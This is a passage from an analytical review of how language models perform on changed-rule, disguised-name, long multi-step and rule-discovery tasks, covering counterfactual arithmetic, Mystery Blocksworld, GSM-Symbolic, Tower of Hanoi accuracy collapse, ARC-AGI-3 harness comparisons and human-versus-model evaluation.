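PaLM-2, which did worse than GPT-4 on most of the other tasks, scored 84% with the usual directions and 91% after the 180° rotation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have been trained on different data and so become familiar with different conventions.

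GPT-4 also got worse at writing programs. On the 53 problems where the counting rule affects whether the standard solution works, its first attempt was right 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. A programmer can't fix this by subtracting 1 from everything in square brackets, because Python also uses square brackets to look things up in dictionaries, where numbers are labels, not positions.

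The loss was much smaller in logic. When Wu and colleagues replaced sensible premises with false ones and told GPT-4 to ignore common sense, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. They point out that if "headphones" has replaced "dogs" in a familiar argument, a model could change the word back and solve the original. This makes the logic task closer to a renaming than to a change of rule.

### Common rules and worked examples

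GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. With written steps, it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. The gap was larger without written steps, where GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the gap looks like another effect of task probability.

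The same thing happened when GPT-4 had to give the finger positions for chords on a guitar with an altered tuning. It did best on "drop-D" tuning, which many guitarists use. On the other altered tunings, its accuracy was generally lower the further they were from standard tuning.

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 worked examples. With 16 of them, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 56.5% to 86.9% in base 11. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. The improvement was slowing, as the last 8 examples added less than three points in base 9. They concluded that more examples were unlikely to remove the gap with base 10 entirely.

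That may be right, but the examples had already removed most of the gap between base 10 and base 9, which shrank from about 60 points to under 12. Sixteen sums cover only a tiny share of the possible two-digit additions, so GPT-4 must have been using something more general than a list of answers. Its scores without examples therefore understate what it could do in base 9. In base 11, however, a single example cut its accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7%. Wu and colleagues suspect this had to do with the letters that base 11 and base 16 use as extra digits.

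Performance on the usual and changed versions tended to rise and fall together. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if each feature (colour, shape, shading and number) is either the same on all three or different on all three. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number, so that exactly two cards had to have the same number. GPT-4 found one missing card 100% of the time under the usual rule and 61% under the changed one. When it had to find all three cards, it succeeded 15% of the time under the usual rule and 3% under the changed one. Models that were better at the usual version of a task were mostly better at the changed version too.

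Wu and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that some of the models' skill transfers between conditions, and they describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. The correlations don't show which part transfers. Both versions of SET require reading the cards and tracking their features, and a model could be good at that while applying only the familiar rule well. The worked examples are better evidence of transfer, because they raised accuracy on the changed rule itself.

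### Are the changed tasks simply harder?

The comparison is fair only if both versions are equally hard, and Wu and colleagues admit they could not guarantee this. Base 11 has one more digit symbol to learn than base 10, and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. Some tasks may have no objective measure of difficulty.

GPT-4 scored much higher on addition in base 8 than in base 9. If smaller bases were harder because they produce longer sums, base 8 should have been the harder of the two. How common each base is in text explains this order better.

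The objection is stronger for music. Wu and colleagues asked for a particular note of a well-known tune, either in its usual key or in another. Someone who remembers the tune as a pattern of intervals can start it in any key, but many musicians would first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. A model that did this would make more mistakes in the unusual key because of the extra step. Wu and colleagues reply that the model was free to use either method, and that needing to go through the usual key is itself a sign of dependence on it. This is a reasonable argument that the model's knowledge is tied to one key, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure, because recalling a note and shifting it works in every key.

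Another objection is that the result is obvious, since any statistical learner does best on what it has seen most. Wu and colleagues agree that the result resembles the gap between training and test performance. But they argue that a learner with the right inductive bias would form a general concept of addition from base-10 sums and use it in other bases. The experiments measure how far a model has done this.

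The scores may also be too high, because a model may have learned from existing text about base 9 and rotated drawings. The gap could be larger for conditions that never appeared in the training text.

All these figures describe models from 2023. In late 2024, o1 was about as accurate on rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks as on common ones, so a current reasoning model would probably lose far less accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9.

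### The same planning problem in two wordings

Renaming avoids much of the dispute over whether the changed version of a problem is harder, because both versions require exactly the same steps. The best-known example comes from Blocksworld, a classic AI planning problem in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. The hand can pick up only a block with nothing on top of it.

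Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The prompt still states what each action requires and what it changes, but it replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. Here is a small problem in both wordings:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. B and C are clear. The hand is empty. | C craves A. Planet A, planet B. Province B, province C. Harmony. |
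| Goal | A is on B. | A craves B. |
| Example of a rule | To pick up a block, it must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty. | To attack an object, province and planet must be true of it, and harmony must be true. |
| Plan | Unstack C from A. Put down C. Pick up A. Stack A on B. | Feast C from A. Succumb C. Attack A. Overcome A from B. |

Every line on the right is a word-for-word translation of the line on the left. A conventional planning program treats the names as arbitrary labels, so changing them does not affect it.

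Disguising the problems greatly lowered the scores of language models without reasoning training. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested models on 600 problems in each wording. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and under 1% of the disguised ones. The preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. With random strings of characters as names, it solved 37.3%.

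Words like "attack" and "feast" could mislead a model because they have meanings of their own, but o1 did even worse with random strings, which have none. Misleading associations therefore can't be the whole explanation. Familiar words probably help a model keep track of which conditions hold, and they may also help it recall solutions to similar problems. The rise from under 1% to 52.8% shows that reasoning training helped a great deal, but the remaining 45-point gap shows that o1 still depended heavily on the wording.

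Later models depend less on familiar names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on several kinds of planning problem. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many problems as a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered the models' scores, but by less than in earlier tests.

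### New names and numbers in school mathematics

Mystery Blocksworld replaces ordinary words with very strange ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made a much milder change. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in the blanks to make 50 new versions of each.

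Mirzadeh and colleagues tested about 25 models. A model's score varied from one set of 100 versions to the next, and most models did worse on average than they had on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers concluded that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. However, the drops were much smaller for the strongest models, and GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original problems and the new versions.

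Ivanova and colleagues criticised the statistics in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). Some variation between sets is inevitable even if a model is equally good at all of them. Suppose that a model has a chance *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly. The standard deviation of its score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, this is 0.04, or four percentage points. Such a model would often score 76% on one set and 84% on another with no change in ability. If some questions are much harder than others, the expected spread is somewhat smaller. So the variation between sets is not, on its own, evidence of fragile reasoning.

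The lower averages are better evidence, because chance should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. But the critics also noticed that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and a model that makes more arithmetic slips may still have understood the problem. The models may also have seen the original questions and answers during training, in which case the original scores would be too high and the new ones would be closer to the models' real ability.

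### Changed rules after reinforcement learning

If reasoning training teaches a general procedure, models with this training should cope better with a changed rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) on MATH, a set of competition problems, rewarding correct final answers.

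In the first experiment, the 7B model scored 74.04% on the test problems after training on a separate set, and 74.00% after training on the test problems themselves. Seeing the exact questions in advance made almost no difference, so by the usual standard the model seemed to generalise perfectly to new instances.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote test problems so that each one explicitly stated a false mathematical rule and required the solver to use it. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3B model and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7B model.

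One problem reversed part of the order of operations, so that addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division. The task was to evaluate (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) at *x* = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model followed the ordinary order and answered 1. Another problem defined average speed as time divided by distance. For a car that travels 120 km in two hours, this gives 1/60, but the model answered 60.

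Chen and colleagues asked three doctoral students to check 50 of the rewritten problems. The students judged about 93% unambiguous and about 95% solvable, so faulty problems can explain only a small part of the fall of 28 to 34 points.

Chen and colleagues' claim that the failures show pattern matching instead of flexible deduction is stronger than their experiment supports. The models still solved over a third of the rewritten problems, where an answer counted as correct only if it followed the false rule. There was no comprehension check, so some models may have treated a strange definition as a mistake and silently corrected it. Chen and colleagues also didn't report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether the training made them more or less likely to apply the usual rules. The models were also small, and larger ones may follow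 false rules much more reliably.

### Problems that also hide a fact

Some newer tests use "counterfactual" for a more demanding kind of question. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three steps of counterfactual reasoning: working out the hidden facts from what happened (abduction), changing one condition (intervention) and working out the result (prediction). They point out that adding 27 and 62 in base 9 involves no abduction, because the prompt states everything the solver needs.

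One of their word problems does require it. Catering trays cost $68 each, less a 14% discount, plus an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total. What would 11 trays cost?

1. Six trays at $68 cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 is the fee for six trays, so the fee is $0.50 per tray.
2. The order changes from six trays to 11, and the fee stays the same.
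3. Eleven trays cost $748, or $643.28 after the discount. Adding $5.50 in fees gives $648.78.

An easier version of the same problem states the fee. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of problems when the prompt gave the hidden value and 68.6% when the model had to infer it. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.1% and 82.2%. These losses come mostly from having to infer the value, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can follow an unfamiliar rule.

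Vashishtha and colleagues also used short computer programs. The model saw a program with one or more hidden inputs and its output for a known input, and had to say what the output could have been for a different known input. Several hidden values often fit the evidence. The scores below count an answer as correct only if it lists every possible output and no others:

| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | "While" loops | Three hidden inputs |
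|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |

Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when the prompt revealed the hidden inputs. Vashishtha and colleagues write that these models scored less than half as well when they had to infer the inputs, but their results support this only for programs with three hidden inputs. On the other programs, o4-mini got at least 74% completely right. Under the strict scoring, a model could also understand the program, find one valid hidden value and still fail because it missed another.

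They then trained smaller models using only programs with simple branches, and compared imitation of a stronger model's solutions with reinforcement learning. Imitation raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on simple branches from 13.9% to 59.0%, but lowered its score on "while" loops from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%. It also improved the model's performance on word problems like the catering one, although the training had included only code.

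So reinforcement learning on one kind of problem can teach a strategy that carries over to others, though the transfer to loops was small in absolute terms. Vashishtha and colleagues used o4-mini to grade the written reasoning. According to its grades, the trained models usually chose the right strategy on the harder programs but made errors carrying it out. GPT-4 also seemed to be carrying out a real procedure badly when it shifted letters the wrong way in the cipher experiments.

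### Open-ended "what if" questions

The newest of these tests goes furthest beyond changing a single stated rule. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions about science, history and society from sources such as the web series *xkcd What If*. A typical question might be what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. The model has to supply the causes and effects that follow from the changed condition. This requires a lot of knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain, and many different answers can be good.

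Wang and colleagues therefore graded the explanation rather than the conclusion. They used GPT-5.4 to break each answer into causal claims and check whether the answer supported each claim. GPT-5.4 also graded the answer against a list of question-specific requirements, such as staying true to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts.

GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. A model can lose points for mentioning a plausible effect but leaving out the steps that lead to it, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. They agreed fairly well with human graders' scores, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the human graders.

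The types of error are more relevant to changed rules than the overall scores are. Wang and colleagues counted how often each error occurred in answers that scored below 60. Drifting away from the premise, the error most like adding in base 10 when the question says base 9, appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's and between 35% and 39% of the other models'. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common in every model, appearing in 49.3% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's. So even in their weak answers, the two leading models mostly kept to the changed premise but often failed to explain what would follow from it.

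The benchmark lacks the matching real-world questions that Wu and colleagues' design would have required. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from the changed premise. The same models might leave similar gaps when explaining why smartphones spread as they actually did.

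## Longer problems and rules that must be discovered

Most of the tests so far changed one rule or a few names in a short problem whose procedure the model had probably seen before. A problem can also be unfamiliar because it combines known steps in a longer or new arrangement, or because the solver has to discover its rules. These two kinds of problem need separate tests, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

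### Multiplication as a graph of small steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied problems that combine many simple steps, including multiplication and logic grid puzzles. They drew each problem as a computation graph, in which every node is a value the solver works out and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 goes roughly like this:

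1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Write down 3 and carry 6.
3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
4. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
5. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

The depth of the graph is the number of steps in its longest chain of dependent steps. Here that chain has four steps (63, then the carried 6, then 34, then 343). It leaves out 7 × 4 because the solver can work that out at any time before the addition. Larger numbers make the graph both deeper and wider.

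GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. On larger problems, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Another training run made 60 passes through the data and cost $50,000, but it didn't help with larger problems either.

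### Small errors and memorised fragments

Dziri and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. One is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it gets all *n* steps right with probability $p^n$. For *p* = 0.99, this is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. A model could therefore have learned a general procedure and still fail at nearly every long problem.

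Their proof also allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and *c* the chance that a wrong value turns back into the right one. The probability $s_n$ of having the right value after *n* steps is then

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

which settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is tiny, since a model that has gone wrong would get back on track only by luck, and they conclude that accuracy falls exponentially towards a very low level. But suppose that a model checks its work and repairs a mistake 9% of the time at each step. With ε = 0.01, its accuracy levels off at 90% however long the problem is. The assumption suited the models of 2023 better than it suits reasoning models, which often go back over their own steps.

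The other explanation is that the model has memorised fragments of computation graphs and matches new problems to them. The two explanations predict different errors:

| | Compounding errors | Matching memorised fragments |
|---|---|---|
| What lowers accuracy | More steps | Fragments that were rare in training |
| Where the first error falls | Equally likely at any step | At an unfamiliar fragment |
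| Right answers after wrong working | Rare | Common when the answer is familiar |

Dziri and colleagues found signs of both. They checked every value in the models' written steps and distinguished local errors, where a model miscalculates from correct values, from propagation errors, where it calculates correctly from wrong values. Propagation errors were usually more common, as compounding predicts. But the fragments needed for problems GPT-3 solved had appeared more often in its training data than those needed for problems it failed. This correlation is not conclusive, because common fragments may also be easier. Among correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% followed working that contained at least one mistake.

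A model can also get part of an answer right by using a shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 289 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 = 63. Dziri and colleagues predicted from the statistics of multiplication that models would pick up this pattern, and the models did.

The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on rot-13 and letter rotation give cleaner evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. In one experiment, the networks practised the two operations in one order and were tested on the other. Both orders give the same result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. The networks always gave the right answer with the wrong intermediate step. A network that repeats the practised order would produce this pattern, whereas random slips can't.

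Problem length had a similar effect. Networks trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. They added or removed letters to keep the chain of thought at its usual length. Shorter strings take less work, so compounding errors can't explain the failure on three-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same kind of puzzle. But an 8-billion-parameter model that has just trained on thousands of nearly identical puzzles may be more rigid than one that hasn't.

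### The dispute over accuracy collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of reasoning models on long problems. One of its puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for any number of disks, but *n* disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

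Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Every reasoning model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

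Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results mostly reflected the design of the experiments. One objection concerned output limits. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. The models failed well before that, but Lawsen argued that they had stopped early rather than being unable to continue, and cited a response in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255. This answers the objection well, because a model that merely stopped early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves.

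Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds *k* people can carry *N* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing with six or more. They removed those cases and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

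Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may take little more than recall. Both points seem correct. Writing the program tests whether a model knows a famous algorithm, and listing thousands of moves tests whether it can carry one out reliably, but neither task requires the model to discover an unfamiliar rule.

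Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but went wrong after about four moves of the 11-move River Crossing. A single error rate per move can't explain this, because it would make the shorter puzzle easier. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. Another possible explanation is that each move in River Crossing is harder to choose, because it takes some search, while the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by following a simple rule. These explanations overlap, because a solver who had never seen the Tower of Hanoi would have to search there too, and the puzzle is easy partly because the solver already knows the procedure.

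### Does a sudden drop need a special explanation?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors can accumulate to produce the same "collapse" in accuracy that would be expected if reasoning itself broke down at a certain problem size. In their account, a model makes slight mistakes about which earlier tokens to attend to. These add up over a long, repetitive problem, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The formula $p^n$ does not fit their data well, because accuracy stays near 100% for a while before it falls.

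Their own formula has two adjustable quantities, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can go. For *q* = 2, it reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where *a* is the accuracy and *c* the length of the problem. With an illustrative *r* of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. This looks like a collapse even though the noise rate never changes.

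Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including addition and the Tower of Hanoi. It fitted most results well but failed completely in one case. Many curves with two adjustable numbers can follow a plateau and a drop, so the fit doesn't prove that accumulated noise is the cause, but it does show that a sudden drop is weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning.

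Engineers can also reduce the error rate by changing the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed over a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. A model that made one error in every thousand moves would have had practically no chance of doing this. The result shows that language models can take part in very long calculations, but the puzzle has a well-known procedure.

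### How seeing less can help a model generalise

A chain of thought keeps all the earlier steps in the model's context. The model can check its work against them, but it is also exposed to more patterns that happen to fit the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, isolated this effect by training small networks to evaluate nested expressions in which each result is reduced to its last digit. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

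One network read the full written record of the calculation at every step. A recursive version of the same network opened a fresh context for each sub-problem and returned only the answer. While it worked on double(2), its context did not include the rest of the expression.

Both versions were almost perfect on new problems whose records were no longer than those in training. On records 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the full-record network scored 14.2% and the recursive one 99.6%. On records more than five times the limit, the full-record network scored 9.7% and the recursive one 76.4%. Guessing a digit at random would score about 10%.

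Yang and colleagues tested what the full-record network had learned by planting a shortcut in the training problems. In every problem, an intermediate value from deep inside the calculation equaled the final answer, so a network could succeed by copying it. Both networks were then tested on problems where the two differed. The full-record network gave the intermediate value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive network, which had no access to the intermediate value when it produced its answer, was right 87.3% of the time.

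Yang and colleagues also give a proof, which assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. Let *x* be the full record and Π(*x*) the part that belongs to the current sub-problem. The recursive network's rule has the form *g*(Π(*x*)), so nothing outside the sub-problem can change its answer. Suppose the full-record network finds a rule *f* that is shorter than the shortest such *g*. Then *f* must depend on irrelevant information outside Π(*x*), because otherwise it would itself have the form *g*(Π(*x*)) and could not be shorter than the shortest such rule. Such a network can solve a sub-problem inside a familiar record and fail when given the same sub-problem alone.

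Yang and colleagues prove that a network reading the whole record can imitate the recursive one with little overhead, so the full-record network had the capacity for the right rule. It failed because its inductive bias favoured a shorter rule that fitted the same data. This weakens any inference from failure on unfamiliar problems to a limit on what a type of network can represent.

Isolation also has limits. The proof covers only sub-problems that appeared in training, and the recursive network's accuracy dropped when the sub-problems themselves became longer. The training records also marked where each sub-problem began and ended. Outside such a controlled setting, deciding which information a sub-problem needs can be the hard part.

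### Rules that nobody states

In the ARC-AGI tests, unlike the puzzles above, the solver has to work out the rules. The tests began with a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format.

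In a made-up example, the first pair's "before" grid has a blue shape of three squares and a red shape of five, and only the red shape remains in the "after" grid. The rule could be "keep red" or "keep the largest". In the second pair, a red shape of two squares disappears and a green shape of four stays, which rules out "keep red" but still fits "keep the largest". Once the solver has the rule, removing the smaller shapes from a new grid is trivial.

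*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the first high score on ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% by OpenAI's o3. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. Newer models have done better.

In the static puzzles, the examples contain all the evidence the solver will get. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-3 moves from static to interactive reasoning. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the solver has to find out what its actions do, what the other objects do and what counts as winning. The benchmark avoids language and assumes no knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and space.

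One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, worked it out in a setting where it could write and run programs:

1. It started with movement and wrote a program for finding routes through the maze.
2. It added rules for combat.
3. It modelled how the patrols move.
4. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what the game actually showed.

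The comparison lets a player discover a missing rule. If the player's model of the game predicts that a route is clear but something blocks it, the model needs another rule. Such a model is close to what researchers mean by a world model that predicts the effects of actions, except that Astra wrote much of its model down as code.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

About 500 members of the public played the games before ARC-AGI-3 was released. People can solve every game, though individual participants may not have solved all of them. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions used by the players who completed it. A model's score depends on both which levels it completes and how few actions it uses compared with this baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it solved half the games.

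The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) contrasts model scores below 1% with a human score of 100%. The best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored 0.50% after rescoring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, interprets results on interactive benchmarks as a sign of fundamental gaps in language models' ability to explore and adapt.

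By September that reading was out of date. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, a harness being the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored as follows at different levels of reasoning effort:

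| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once leading models understood a game's mechanics, they generally played about as efficiently as people. It had expected that models might solve the games but need much more exploration than people.

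### What the harness gap changes

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's scores in the two harnesses differ by 36 points. It scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. A low score can therefore mean that a model never found the rules, or that it found them and then lost track of them.

This also matters for the earlier scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before Astra, scored 7.8% in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept that reasoning and condensed older material, Sol completed all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first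 level. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with its findings.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common interface for comparing models from different companies, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The Standard harness is reasonable for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems the better test of whether a model can discover rules at all, because people who play the games also remember their earlier thinking. Neither harness exactly matches the conditions for the human participants, who had no scratch pad.

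Comparisons that mix the harnesses are misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also bases its claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" on the 99.9%. The improvement when both models use the Standard harness, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, is still very large.

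The Standard harness does have one advantage for research on world models. Astra has to use notes to retain what it learns early in a game, and people can read them. Astra recorded where objects were, how mechanisms interacted and which actions to take next, in a compact notation it made up as it played. One entry gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. In the Provider Adapter, part of this information is in reasoning that outsiders can't see.

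### Training for the benchmark

A high score may not show that a model can handle structurally novel tasks. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the scores above, which come from a semi-private set of games separate from the public ones. But a developer could train a model on the public games and thousands of similar ones. The model might learn that such games tend to contain mazes, patrols and rotating mechanisms, and a hidden game would then be closer to a new task variant than to a structurally novel task.

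*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* raised a related question about o3 in January 2025. It builds on Chollet's distinction between skill at particular tasks and intelligence, which he relates to how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Practice on similar puzzles can raise a system's score by improving its skill without making it more intelligent. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's score comes from such practice, because they can't measure how similar its training data is to the hidden games. A fairer test would use a new kind of game that developers had no chance to prepare for.

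Practice on similar games doesn't make the result meaningless, because even a model that has played thousands of them has to find out which rules apply in a new one. Astra did this in fewer actions than most of the people who completed the same levels. The older failures are therefore no longer evidence that language models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. It is less clear how far this ability extends. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that its games have deterministic rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

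## How people perform on the same unfamiliar tasks

The argument that poor performance reveals a missing world model assumes that a thinker with a robust world model stays about equally accurate when a problem's content changes, and that people are such thinkers. Most of the experiments described so far can't test the second assumption because they included no people. Researchers who do test people find that content affects them too, sometimes so much that most fail a short logic problem. The argument therefore depends on whether people lose less accuracy than language models when both face the same change under the same conditions.

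### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A native English speaker may accidentally say "I swimmed" or get lost in a long sentence with several nested clauses. These mistakes come from limits on memory and attention rather than from not knowing the rules of English. But someone who fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they have never learned Mandarin does lack the knowledge.

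The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish what a machine knows from how it performs, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on something, which suggests that they do expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

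Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it harder to attribute chimpanzees' failure to learn English to their vocal tract.

Wu and colleagues use the distinction between competence and performance to defend their view of people. They accept that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions, such as base-9 arithmetic, when time is short. But they hypothesise that people have the competence to generalise and can perform reliably if they have enough time to reason and revise.

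Most adults could probably get base-9 sums right by working slowly. But a researcher who blames every human mistake on lack of time and every model mistake on lack of ability is assuming the conclusion. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

### What makes a comparison fair

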